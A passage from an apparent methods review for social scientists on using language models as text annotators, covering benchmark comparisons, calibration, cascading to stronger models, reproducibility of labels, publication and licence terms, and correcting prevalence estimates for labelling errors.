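| Llama Guard (7B) | Yes | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Search for fixed phrases | – | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |

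Llama 3 70B was right on 272 items and GPT-4 on 271. Chao and colleagues chose Llama because anyone can download it, whereas GPT-4 is expensive and OpenAI can change it. They first had to write a new prompt because Llama often refused the task with the one used for GPT-4. The smaller Llama 3 8B often refused even with the new prompt.

The table also suggests that fine-tuning can help. Llama Guard 2, which Meta fine-tuned from Llama 3 8B, was right on only nine fewer items than a model almost nine times its size. Fine-tuning apparently turned a model that would not do the task into one that did it nearly as well as GPT-4.

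### Eighteen social science tasks

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*. In September 2026 they ran 19 language models, eight of them open-weight, on 18 classification tasks with 7,977 texts. They took the tasks, gold labels and prompts from a study by Ziems and colleagues with results from 2023. The prompts contained instructions but no worked examples. They also tested Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted label instead of writing text.

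The table shows a selection. The medians cover 15 of the 18 tasks, because the other three served as a pilot, and some of the F1 medians are calculated from the scores for each task. The prices for open models are what hosting companies charge.

| Model | Open weights | Median macro-F1 | Cost per 1,000 texts | Median calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | 0.669 | $0.86 | 0.189 |
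| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 0.653 | $7.90 | 0.073 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.646 | $1.02 | 0.233 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 0.639 | $6.08 | 0.066 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 0.611 | $0.055 | 0.285 |
| GLM 5.3 | Yes | 0.606 | $0.50 | 0.168 |
| Qwen3 235B | Yes | 0.604 | $0.050 | 0.307 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 0.582 | $0.12 | 0.333 |
| Jev | No | 0.581 | $0.027 | 0.157 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 0.525 | $0.043 | 0.287 |

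The best open model, Gemma 4 31B, scored six points below the best closed model and cost about a sixteenth as much. It also scored higher than two much larger open models, Qwen3 235B and gpt-oss-120b.

At these prices, labelling the sociologist's 50,000 posts would cost about $304 with Claude Opus 5, $43 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and $2.75 with Gemma. Fine-tuning instead of using Opus would save at most the cost of six hours' work. For a study of this size, the reason to fine-tune has to be accuracy or independence from the provider.

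The last column shows how far a model's stated confidence can be trusted. Ibrahim and Zaki asked each language model for a number from 0 to 100 with its label. They sorted the labels into 15 bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub>/n) |acc<sub>b</sub> − conf<sub>b</sub>|,

where n is the total number of labels, n<sub>b</sub> the number in bin b, acc<sub>b</sub> their accuracy and conf<sub>b</sub> their average confidence. A model that is 90% confident and right 70% of the time has an error of 0.20. Jev's probabilities were better calibrated than the stated confidence of 16 of the 19 language models, but worse than that of the three largest Claude models.

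Gold labels can correct much of this overconfidence. Ibrahim and Zaki used the pilot tasks to fit one number per model that shrinks its confidence towards 50%. For Gemma, a stated 95% becomes about 61%. Gemma's median calibration error on the other tasks fell from 0.285 to 0.106, while Jev's fell only from 0.157 to 0.121, so Jev lost its advantage over Gemma.

Confidence scores can be useless on a particular task even when the median across tasks is good. One task was to rate how far replies in a peer-support forum explore the other person's feelings. Jev was at least 90% confident in its labels for 78% of these replies, but only 38% of those labels were correct, compared with 33% for guessing. On features of Indian English dialect, by contrast, labels with at least 90% confidence were 92% accurate. Researchers therefore need gold labels for their own task before using confidence to decide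 which labels to keep.

### Passing uncertain texts to a stronger model

Huang and colleagues had sent GPT-4 the items on which their fine-tuned judge's confidence was low. Ibrahim and Zaki tried the same approach with Jev. They kept its label when its confidence reached a threshold and otherwise sent the item to a second model. The figures are medians over the 15 tasks.

| Second model | Threshold | Accuracy of second model alone | Accuracy of both together | Cost compared with second model alone |
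|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.8 | 67.8% | 67.4% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 63.9% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.5 | 62.6% | 63.8% | 84% |

The combination can beat the second model because Jev makes different mistakes. But the gains are small, and the thresholds reported here are favourable choices among six tried on the same test items. With Gemma there is little money to save, and if Jev's price doubled, the combination would cost 47% more than Gemma alone. Sending the uncertain texts to people would also be expensive, because at a threshold of 0.9 they would have to label 62% of the texts in a typical task.

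Jev is itself a commercial product, so using it means depending on a second company. Open decision models could replace it, and Ibrahim and Zaki ran eleven of them on a laptop or a single A100. The best was an unmodified Qwen3.5 4B, with a median macro-F1 of 0.550. A script read the model's probabilities for the permitted labels directly. Three versions of another model, Kev, were trained on the same data but had different base models, and their median rose from 0.419 with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.533 with 9 billion. In these tests, a better base model helped more than special training did.

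### Where a 2023 classifier still wins

Ziems and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on human labels for each task, and scores are available for 17 of the 18 tasks. The table compares these scores with those of the best prompted models of 2026, all as macro-F1 × 100.

| Task | Chance | RoBERTa, fine-tuned in 2023 | Best of 8 open models | Best of all 19 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 33.3 | 71.6 | 30.6 | 31.4 |
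| Emotion | 16.7 | 71.6 | 47.3 | 61.9 |
| Politeness | 33.3 | 75.8 | 66.7 | 67.8 |
| Figurative language | 25.0 | 99.2 | 88.6 | 92.5 |
| Humour | 49.5 | 73.1 | 63.2 | 69.3 |
| Implicit hate | 16.7 | 62.5 | 48.0 | 59.7 |
| Ideology of news articles | 33.3 | 85.1 | 71.3 | 82.6 |
| Power | 49.5 | 72.7 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Toxicity prediction | 50.0 | 64.6 | 59.8 | 63.0 |
| Ideology in books | 33.3 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
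| Misinformation | 50.0 | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.9 |
| Persuasion, single texts | 14.3 | 52.0 | 60.6 | 72.4 |
| Discourse acts | 14.3 | 49.6 | 66.7 | 71.1 |
| Semantic change | 50.0 | 62.3 | 76.8 | 84.9 |
| Stance | 33.3 | 36.1 | 74.3 | 75.8 |
| Persuasion, conversations | 50.0 | 33.3 | 64.0 | 75.0 |
| Dialect features | 3.3 | 3.0 | 54.8 | 59.8 |

RoBERTa beat all 19 language models on nine tasks and all the open models on ten. It lost by more than 20 points on six tasks.

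RoBERTa mostly lost on tasks where its own training had gone badly. Its median score was 73 on the nine tasks it won and 51 on the eight it lost. The best large model's median differed less, at 68 on the tasks RoBERTa won and 74 on those it lost.

Training seems to have failed altogether on three tasks. RoBERTa did about as well as guessing on stance and dialect features. On persuasion in conversations it scored 33.3, exactly what a classifier gets by giving every text the same label when two labels are equally common. It is unclear from these scores whether RoBERTa had too few training examples or poor settings. RoBERTa lost on all three tasks with seven or more labels, which fits a shortage of examples per label, but it also lost on stance and semantic change, which have only three and two labels.

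Fine-tuning's wins seem to have more to do with how the annotators applied their labels. On the empathy task, Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 91% of the replies that did not explore the other person's feelings, but only 4% of those labelled as exploring them strongly. Its threshold for strong exploration was much higher than the annotators'. RoBERTa could learn the annotators' threshold from their labels, while the prompted models had only the instructions. A few worked examples in the prompt might have narrowed the gap.

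The emotion results also support this. Two of the small open decision models, decider-2b and Von, scored 81.0 and 76.6, higher than RoBERTa and every large model. But they scored only about 40 on figurative language, where Claude Opus 5 scored 92. They had probably learned something specific to this kind of emotion label, perhaps from the same public dataset.

The comparison favours the large models by picking the best of 19 on the test items themselves, but it uses prompts written in 2023, which may put them at a disadvantage. A researcher who fine-tunes today can also choose a newer base model than RoBERTa, which might do better on the tasks where RoBERTa failed.

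### The case for starting small

Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with small, open models. They argue that published benchmark scores cannot show whether a model measures the right thing in a particular study, so researchers have to validate the labels anyway. Reproducibility then matters more than a few benchmark points when choosing a model, and work is easier to reproduce with a small model that anyone can download and run. They recommend building a small benchmark for the task that tests the whole procedure, not just the model.

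They also warn about weak baselines. Of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than older numerical methods, 60 understated how well the older methods did. Fine-tuned annotators can look good for the same reason. For example, the substitute that Carammia and colleagues trained looked good compared with GPT-4 given a simple prompt.

Researchers can use a smaller model if they fine-tune it. Without fine-tuning, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters had a median macro-F1 of only 0.278 in the September 2026 comparison. In tests by Salinas and colleagues, judges with fewer than 7 billion parameters that had not been fine-tuned could not beat a rule that always picks the longer answer. Fine-tuned models with far fewer than 7 billion parameters can do well, as BERT and ALBERT did in earlier sections. So a researcher who has only a laptop has more reason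 to fine-tune than one who can run a 31-billion-parameter model.

### Tuning the prompt instead of the model

Salinas and colleagues looked for the best way to use an open model as a judge without changing its parameters. They tested 4,480 configurations, combining seven open models, 80 prompts, four temperatures, and the choice of judging each pair once or in both orders. They ran all of them on 400 human-labelled comparisons, then 1,200 of them on 1,200 comparisons, and finally 400 of those on 3,548, favouring configurations that were accurate for their cost at each cut.

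The choice of model mattered most, followed closely by the output format. Asking for a score from 0 to 10 for each answer worked best. Judging each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results helped. Higher temperatures hurt, as did asking the judge to explain its verdict or answer the question itself first. A worked example in the prompt helped the large models but hurt the small ones.

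They then tested the best small, medium and large judge on new comparisons from the same source, Chatbot Arena, and on the PandaLM test.

| Judge | Agreement with people, Chatbot Arena | Agreement with people, PandaLM test | Cost per 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the longer answer | 42% | 60% | – |
| PandaLM-7B, fine-tuned | 38% | 62% | $6.00 |
| JudgeLM-7B, fine-tuned | 42% | – | $8.60 |
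| GPT-4o mini with the Arena-Hard prompt | 50% | – | $1.20 |
| Tuned open judge, under 10B | 45% | 67% | $0.21 |
| Tuned open judge, up to 32B | 47% | 78% | $0.48 |
| Tuned open judge, up to 72B | 49% | 76% | $0.48 |

On the Chatbot Arena comparisons, JudgeLM did no better than always picking the longer answer, while the largest open judge almost matched GPT-4o mini. On the PandaLM test, the medium judge scored 78%. Salinas and colleagues compare this with the older GPT-4 result of 67%, but the newer GPT-4 and JudgeLM-33B both scored 75–76%. The medium judge, which was not fine-tuned, is therefore about level with both, still a good result for a model that had never seen PandaLM's data.

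It is less clear how much of this came from the tuning. In an earlier experiment on Chatbot Arena data, the same team gave three sizes of Qwen2.5 a default prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model agreed with people 45% of the time, the 32-billion model 48% and the 72-billion model 50%. The tuned judges scored 45%, 47% and 49%. The samples differed, but there is no sign that the search found anything much better than a sensible default. The search may be mainly useful for ruling out bad prompts, since agreement varied widely between prompts for the same model.

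The search also costs a fixed amount, about $2,000, on top of the human labels it needs. The medium judge recovers this after about 40,000 comparisons when measured against a GPT-4 judge at $50 per 1,000 comparisons, and after 2.8 million when measured against GPT-4o mini. A researcher with a similar task can avoid most of that cost by starting from the published settings and checking them on a few hundred gold labels.

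## Can other researchers reproduce the labels?

Other researchers can try to reproduce a study's labels in three ways. They can rerun the same model on the same texts, which should give the same labels. They can retrain the model on the same data, which should give similar accuracy and mostly the same labels. Or they can use an unrelated annotator instead and check whether they reach the same finding, such as 31% opposition to data centres.

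| Test | What other researchers need | What open weights contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The fine-tuned model file, the prompt, the texts, and the same software and hardware | Nearly everything, except for a few near-ties |
| Retrain | The base model, the training texts and labels, the code and settings | The base model |
| Replace | The codebook, the texts and the gold labels | Nothing |

Only replacing the annotator with a different model is likely to expose an error in the original labels. A substitute that mistakes sarcastic praise for support will make the same mistake on every rerun, and a retrained copy will probably learn it again from the same training labels. Researchers can try a replacement before publication by prompting an open model from another family. If one model labels 31% of the texts as opposition and the other labels 24%, the researchers need the gold labels to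 tell which is further off.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Even at temperature zero, rounding can change a label. A computer rounds each sum to a fixed number of digits, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) is 0.1.

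The differences inside a language model are much smaller and matter only when two labels are nearly tied. Many models calculate in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 8 and 16 come in steps of 0.0625. Suppose the model's scores for "against" and "neutral" are 12.5 and 12.4375, one step apart. The softmax function turns them into probabilities of 51.6% and 48.4% (ignoring the third label), and a rounding difference of one step can make the two scores equal. Rounding differences also build up from layer to layer, so they can close slightly larger gaps too.

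In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the same prompt can produce different outputs mainly because the load on the server varies (quoted in Willison, 2025). A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many people are using the server at that moment. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) explains that the software splits long sums into different blocks for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions. The model does not read the other users' texts when it answers a request, whereas it reads all the tweets that Pipal and colleagues put together in one prompt. Many people had blamed the parallel design of graphics cards, which carry out thousands of calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time, but the company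 argued that the calculations for a token usually include no sum that depends on which one finishes first.

Thinking Machines rewrote the routines that do these sums to keep the order the same for every batch size. In a summary by Zhu (2025), also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs with the standard routines, but all produced the same output with the rewritten ones. LMSYS, the organisation that released Vicuna, has since built the method into SGLang, its open program for running language models. Morph (2026), in another post with the same title, reports an overhead of about 34%. That is a lot for a company with millions of users, but it would add only about a minute to the three minutes that JudgeLM-7B needed for 5,000 pairs.

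A researcher should expect fewer than 80 different answers to a labelling question, because two outputs count as different if they differ in a single word, and once one word differs, the rest of the text may too. A classification head makes only one decision per post, while a model that reasons before it answers makes hundreds, and a different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different label. Labels are therefore easier to reproduce if the substitute gives the label before any reasoning.

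Researchers who run the model themselves also control the batches. If they process the same texts in the same order and batch size, on the same computer with the same software, they will normally get identical labels without any special routines. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (Chaganti, 2026), a study of small models that label news articles, relies on this and describes reruns with fixed weights at temperature zero as deterministic. But a colleague with another graphics card or a newer software version may still get a few different labels, because either difference can also change the order of the sums. Fang and colleagues warn that the computing environment can affect labels even with open models.

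The researcher can easily check how much this matters by labeling the same 1,000 posts on two different machines, or with two batch sizes, and counting the labels that change. If none do, the true share of posts whose labels would change is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence (3 divided by the number of posts tested), or at most about 150 of the sociologist's 50,000 posts.

### Quantisation changes the model

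Many people run an open model in quantised form, which compresses it by storing each parameter with fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16. The software divides the parameters into small blocks and rounds each parameter to the nearest of a few permitted values, at most 16 with 4 bits. If a block's parameters range from −0.7 to 0.7 and the permitted values are 0.1 apart, a parameter of 0.234 becomes 0.2. With 4 bits, an 8-billion-parameter model shrinks from 16 gigabytes to 4, plus a little for the scale of each block.

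This rounding happens once, when someone creates the file, unlike the effect of batch size. The quantised model can give the same labels every time, but they may differ from the original model's. The Qwen student lost almost four points of macro-F1 when da Cruz Filho and colleagues converted it to 8 bits. Two researchers who both report using "Llama 3.1 8B" may therefore have used models that give different labels. Chaganti avoided this problem by testing every local model in the 4-bit format it would be used in.

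A hash can identify the model file, because it changes if even one parameter changes. Anyone who downloads the model can compute the hash and compare it with the published one.

### One open model, thirty hosts

A model's name is an even less precise identifier when companies other than its developer run the model. Ibrahim and Zaki sent their requests through OpenRouter, a service that forwards each one to a company offering the chosen model. They published a record of which companies answered.

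| Model | Open weights | Companies that answered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 20 |
| GLM 5.3 | Yes | 30 |

The open models came from far more hosts than the closed ones because anyone may run an open model. Each host chooses its own hardware and software, and possibly its own level of quantisation, which the record does not list. The scores for GLM 5.3 are therefore an average over up to 30 slightly different annotators. The record comes from logs of individual requests, which could also show whether some hosts gave worse labels than others.

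Differences between hosts also complicate other comparisons. Ibrahim and Zaki ran three tasks with and without a prompt line asking for a confidence score, to check whether it changed the labels. Accuracy typically rose or fell by 1.7 points, and GLM 5.3 gained 11.4 points on recognising types of implicit hate. Part of that may come from the extra line and part from a different mix of hosts. A researcher who has to rent an open model should choose one host, record its name and the date, and ask what precision it uses.

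For two small models that they ran themselves, Ibrahim and Zaki used fixed versions from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, and identified them by hash. The published record gives the hash of only one and just the name of the other. It also identifies some of the additional decision models only by name, such as "Mapika/decider-0.8b". If the developer uploads a new version under that name, a reader has to work out from the dates of the experiment which version the study used.

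### Training the same model again

Retraining a model is less predictable than rerunning it because training involves chance. A random number generator sets the starting values of LoRA's matrix A and shuffles the training examples. Changing the seed, the number that starts the generator, gives a different model even with the same data and settings.

Chaganti measured how much accuracy varied across three training runs that differed only in their seeds. Each run trained a copy of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters on the output of an open 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 for 401 news articles. The models learned to write a summary and assign five labels, such as sentiment, urgency and tone. On 93 new articles, the tone label was correct for 11 articles (11.8%) in the worst run and 54 (58.1%) in the best. Average accuracy over all five labels was 46.9%, 54.6% and 64.5% in the three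 runs. A researcher who did only one run could have reported any of these averages as the accuracy of the method.

The test set is small, but all three students labelled the same articles, so the gap comes from training. The students tended to give nearly every article one of just two tones, and the worst run may have used the wrong two. The summaries hardly varied in quality, passing 74.5% to 76.1% of the checks. Students of another teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, also varied less, with average accuracy over the five labels ranging from 53.5% to 61.1%.

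These results probably exaggerate the problem for most annotation studies, because the student was very small, the training set had only 401 articles, and some labels were rare. The study also has no human gold labels, and it counts a student's label as correct when it matches the majority of three commercial and open judges. A larger model trained on several thousand balanced examples should vary less, but each study has to measure how much less.

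Three runs are too few to estimate mean accuracy well. For tone, the mean was 34.1%, and the 95% interval from three runs extends almost 58 points either way, which covers every accuracy from 0 to about 92%. With ten runs and the same spread, the interval would extend about 17 points either way. Ten runs of a small model may cost only a few dollars, so there is little reason to stop at three.

The extra models can also help with labelling. All three students agreed on the sentiment of 67 articles, and 77.6% of those labels were correct, compared with 50% for the other 26 articles. A researcher could have a person review the articles on which the models disagree. But agreement did not indicate higher accuracy for every label. For depth of coverage, accuracy was 44.4% when the students agreed and 52.6% when they did not.

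Publishing the seed helps, but retraining with it may still produce a different model. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so small rounding differences on another graphics card can grow over thousands of steps. It makes more sense to test whether a retrained model is equivalent to the original. The researcher decides in advance how much accuracy the retrained model may lose on the gold labels and how often it must agree with the original. Accuracy alone is not enough, since equally accurate models can mislabel different posts.

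### What to publish

The first rows of this list are needed for rerunning the model, the middle rows for retraining it and the last for replacing it.

| Item | What it should include |
|---|---|
| Weights | The complete fine-tuned model, or the LoRA correction and the exact base model, in the format used for labelling |
| Hash | A code for every model file, including the base model |
| Prompt | The full text with all spaces and markers, the order of the labels, any thresholds, and the length at which long texts were cut |
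| Software and hardware | Versions of all programs, the type of graphics card, the numerical precision and the batch size |
| Training labels | An identifier for each text, its label, who or what assigned it and when, and whether it was used for training or validation |
| Code | The scripts for cleaning, training and labelling, with the learning rate and all seeds |
| Gold set | The texts, the codebook, and each person's label from before they settled their disagreements |

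The LoRA correction is small enough to attach to an article, but it is useless without the base model. Companies can remove old models from Hugging Face, so the researcher should also keep a copy of the base model and, if its licence allows, deposit it in a public archive.

If a gold set is published online, developers may include it in the training data of later models, which would spoil it as a test for them. Keeping a few hundred items private, and testing other people's annotators on them on request, reduces this risk. Releasing a fine-tuned model's weights may also expose passages the model memorised from its training texts. If those texts were patient records, the weights may have to stay in the hospital too.

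### Is a classifier a competing model?

When the training labels come from a commercial model, the contract with its provider may also restrict what the researcher can publish. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement gives the customer ownership of the output but forbids using it to develop "artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". It makes an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as the customer does not distribute them or make them commercially available to third parties. OpenAI's older *Business terms* contain the same exception in slightly different words.

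Under these terms, the sociologist may train a classifier on GPT-4's labels and use it to label 50,000 posts. If the sociologist publishes the classifier's weights, the exception no longer applies, but publication breaches the ban only if the classifier competes with OpenAI. Whether a narrow classifier competes depends on how one reads the ban.

On a narrow reading, a model competes only if customers could use it in place of an OpenAI product. A classifier that only sorts posts about data centres into three groups has no such customers. The exception would then only reassure businesses that build classifiers for their own use.

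On a broad reading, the substitute competes with OpenAI because it does work that the researcher would otherwise have paid the company for. The wording partly supports this reading. If classifiers never competed with OpenAI, the company would not have needed an exception for them, let alone one that ends when they are distributed.

The narrow reading seems more natural for a classifier tied to one codebook, but is harder to defend for a general judge. Anyone can use JudgeLM to compare answers to almost any question, a task many people pay OpenAI to do. A safety classifier is also a difficult case, since OpenAI has long offered its own moderation model. The agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration, so a public ruling may never settle the question.

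Publishing the labels is safer than publishing the weights, because the researcher owns the labels and a list of labels is not a model. The agreement defines output as what the service returns in response to the customer's own input, so a reader who trains on someone else's published labels is arguably not using "output" in this sense. But a researcher who publishes labels mainly so that others can build a competing chatbot would have a much weaker case.

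The other large providers have similar rules. According to ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, Anthropic's commercial customers may not use its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without the company's approval. Anthropic's terms for schools contain the same clause. It is broader than OpenAI's because it covers products and services as well as models, and it makes no exception for classifiers. It also forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt to do these things, so even publishing the labels could be risky if "competing" is read broadly. Google's terms for Gemini, like OpenAI's, cover competing models.

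Terms change and differ between account types. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, refer to the Services Agreement, the consumer Terms of Use and other individual agreements. ConductAtlas lists a version of the business agreement dated 1 January 2026, so the researcher should check whether the agreement still includes the exception for classifiers. A copy of the terms from the day of labelling is worth saving with the labels.

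The financial risk for a small study seems limited. The May 2025 agreement normally caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, though the cap does not apply to wilful misconduct. A university may worry more about losing its account, since OpenAI can suspend customers who break the rules.

### Licences for base models and training texts

The licence of the base model also determines what the researcher may publish. Meta released the first LLaMA in 2023 for non-commercial research only, and people had to apply for the weights. The Vicuna Team therefore published only the differences between Vicuna's parameters and LLaMA's, which users had to add to their own copy of LLaMA. The team limited its online demo to non-commercial use, subject to LLaMA's licence and OpenAI's terms for the ChatGPT conversations in the training data. A later version of Vicuna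 was based on Llama 2 and had Llama 2's less restrictive licence.

Researchers can now avoid most of these problems by choosing a suitable base model. Some open models, such as IBM's safety judge Granite Guardian, have the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone change the model and publish the result, even commercially, if they keep the licence and the required notices. Meta's newer Llama licences also allow redistribution, but under more conditions. Since Llama 3.1, anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs has had to put "Llama" at the beginning of its name. Training on an open model's outputs can therefore still carry conditions, but this one is much easier to meet than a requirement to keep the weights private.

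The training texts have their own licences. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues dealt with this in their safety classifier by sorting every prompt by the licence of its source dataset.

| Group | Datasets | Prompts | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 15 | 75,112 | Training both models |
| Non-commercial or copyleft | 4 | 22,332 | Training the research model only |
| Benchmarks | 5 | 6,802 | Testing only |

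Copyleft licences require anyone who publishes a modified version to release it under the same terms. The team's method produces two models, one for general use, trained on the first group alone, and one for research, trained on the first two. Because both have the same teacher, settings and test data, the difference in their scores measures how much the licence restrictions reduce accuracy. But the research model has about 30% more training prompts, so part of any difference may come from the extra data. Training the research model on a random sample of 75,112 prompts from both groups would separate the two effects.

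When the same prompt appeared in both training groups, the team kept the copy whose licence allows commercial use. This choice is sound only if the people who published that copy had the right to license it.

The team's scripts download the public datasets and rebuild the collection, so the team does not redistribute the original prompts. This respects the licences, but rebuilding will fail if a dataset disappears or changes. The sociologist has the same problem with Reddit posts, which users can delete. Publishing a hash of each text beside its identifier and label would at least let other researchers see which texts are missing or have changed since the study.

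### What the distillation disputes have changed

AI companies wrote these clauses with competitors in mind rather than social scientists. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, note that large providers have repeatedly reported industrial-scale distillation, in which a competitor trains its own general model on a provider's outputs. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by monitoring request data, in some cases including links between the IP addresses that requests come from.

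Academic annotation may look a little like distillation to such a system, since it also consists of thousands of requests with the same instructions. It involves far fewer requests, though, and there is no evidence here that providers have blocked researchers for it. Still, a script should save each reply as it arrives, so that the researcher keeps the labels already paid for if the account is suspended. The written rules seem to have changed less than the monitoring. As of its last capture on 21 October 2026, ConductAtlas had recorded no change to OpenAI's business agreement since it began archiving it.

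It has also become easier to find out which model taught another. Rawat and colleagues compare a student with an earlier version of the same model. For each candidate teacher, they calculate how much better the student predicts that teacher's texts than the earlier version does:

f = −(ℓ<sub>S</sub> − ℓ<sub>R</sub>),

where ℓ<sub>S</sub> and ℓ<sub>R</sub> are the average losses per token of the student and the earlier version. The teacher with the highest score is the likely source. In a test with 19 students of known origin and four candidate teachers, this identified the right teacher nearly every time. Simply asking which teacher's texts the student predicts best often gave the wrong answer.

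A researcher who publishes a substitute and names its base model provides both models that this method compares. That hardly matters if the article names the teacher, as it should. The team tested the method on students trained on written solutions to mathematics and reasoning problems. A classifier trained only on one-word labels would give the method far less information than a judge like JudgeLM, which was trained to write GPT-4's explanations.

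### If the weights cannot be published

A researcher who is unwilling to risk a breach can publish everything except the weights. Others can then retrain the substitute from the labels and code, but their model will differ slightly from the original, or with bad luck a lot. They can still recalculate the study's results from the saved labels. If the researcher also publishes the original substitute's output probabilities on the gold set, others can more easily check where their retrained model diverges from it.

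Researchers could also keep the weights on a university server and let other people send texts to it. This arguably does not distribute the model, so OpenAI's exception might still apply. But those people would depend on an API run by someone else, and university servers can shut down too.

The simplest solution is to choose a teacher whose terms allow publication. Using an open-weight teacher may reduce accuracy only slightly, as in the radiology study by Weng and colleagues. Human labels avoid the providers' terms.

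## How do labelling errors change a study's results?

Suppose that 10% of the sociologist's posts are in favour of data centres. One annotator has a sensitivity (another name for recall) of 0.80 and a specificity (the share of posts not in favour that it labels correctly) of 0.95. It correctly labels 0.80 × 10% = 8% of all posts "in favour" and wrongly adds 0.05 × 90% = 4.5%, so the study reports 12.5% support. A second annotator, with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.97, gives 7.5% + 2.7% = 10.2%. If the sociologist uses the first annotator this year and the second next year, support appears to fall by 2.3 points even if the true share is still 10%.

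The second annotator misses more supporters, but its estimate is closer to 10% because its two kinds of error almost cancel out. In the first section's invented test set they cancelled exactly, so the substitute's estimate of the share of supporters was correct even though it had picked out some of the wrong posts. How closely the errors cancel depends on the true level of support. If that rose to 30%, the second annotator's estimate would be 24.6%.

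Real differences between annotators can be much larger. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets. On average, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of them as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%.

### Recovering the true rate

Let θ be the true rate, q<sub>1</sub> the sensitivity and q<sub>0</sub> the specificity. The rate that the annotator reports is

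p = q<sub>1</sub>θ + (1 − q<sub>0</sub>)(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (q<sub>0</sub> + q<sub>1</sub> − 1).

For the first annotator this is 0.075/0.75, and for the second 0.072/0.72, so both give 10%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. Labelling errors also shrink real changes, multiplying them by the formula's denominator, which is called Youden's J. With J = 0.75, a rise in support from 10% to 30% looks like a rise of 15 points.

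The formula fails when J is zero, because the annotator's labels are then unrelated to the truth. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies sampling errors. The estimate is negative when the reported rate is below the false positive rate, 1 − q<sub>0</sub>. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a classifier of review comments had a specificity of 0.968, so the researchers set the estimate to zero whenever the reported rate was below 3.2%. If the annotator reports no cases, the formula cannot estimate how many it missed. This happened in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where a judge with a recall of about 0.2 found no problems in one batch of conversations.

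A less visible failure occurs when error rates are measured on different material from the data they are applied to. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the accuracy of two models on biology questions, using Mistral Large as one of the judges. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. In one biology comparison, applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models favoured the wrong model with high apparent confidence.

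Even a valid correction can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true rate is 50%, both have to exceed about 85% for the correction to improve precision. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena votes met their condition for such an improvement, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

### Errors that differ between groups

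Most studies compare groups or fit a regression. If the annotator has the same error rates in every group, a simple comparison gives a smaller difference than the true one. Suppose 40% of posts from people who live near a planned data centre are against it, compared with 30% of posts from elsewhere. With the first annotator's error rates, the ten-point difference would be measured as 7.5 points. The study may miss the difference, but it would get the direction wrong only by chance.

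Labelling errors do more harm when their rate differs between the groups being compared. Suppose 30% of posts oppose a project, both among people who live nearby and among people who live elsewhere, and the annotator correctly labels 80% of the opposing posts in each group. But people nearby often mention noise or water in passing, so it mislabels 15% of their other posts as opposition, compared with 5% elsewhere. It then reports 34.5% opposition nearby and 27.5% elsewhere. With 1,000 posts in each group, this false difference would be statistically significant (p < 0.001), and a larger sample would make it more significant.

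TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, compared human labels on 448,000 comments with those from Google's Perspective, a classifier of toxic comments. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it disproportionately flagged comments in which people disclosed their race or ethnicity. In a regression with Perspective's labels, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, but this relationship was not detectable with the human labels. When toxicity was a predictor instead, the regression with Perspective's labels missed a relationship that was detectable with the human labels.

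In a least-squares regression with one predictor, random labelling errors can only weaken an effect. TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out that this does not hold in general for logistic regression or for several predictors, although many researchers believe it does. If a study controls for toxicity but measures it badly, it removes only part of toxicity's influence, and the rest can bias the coefficient of another variable. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 studies that used trained text classifiers and found that 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for the errors.

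### How often do the conclusions change?

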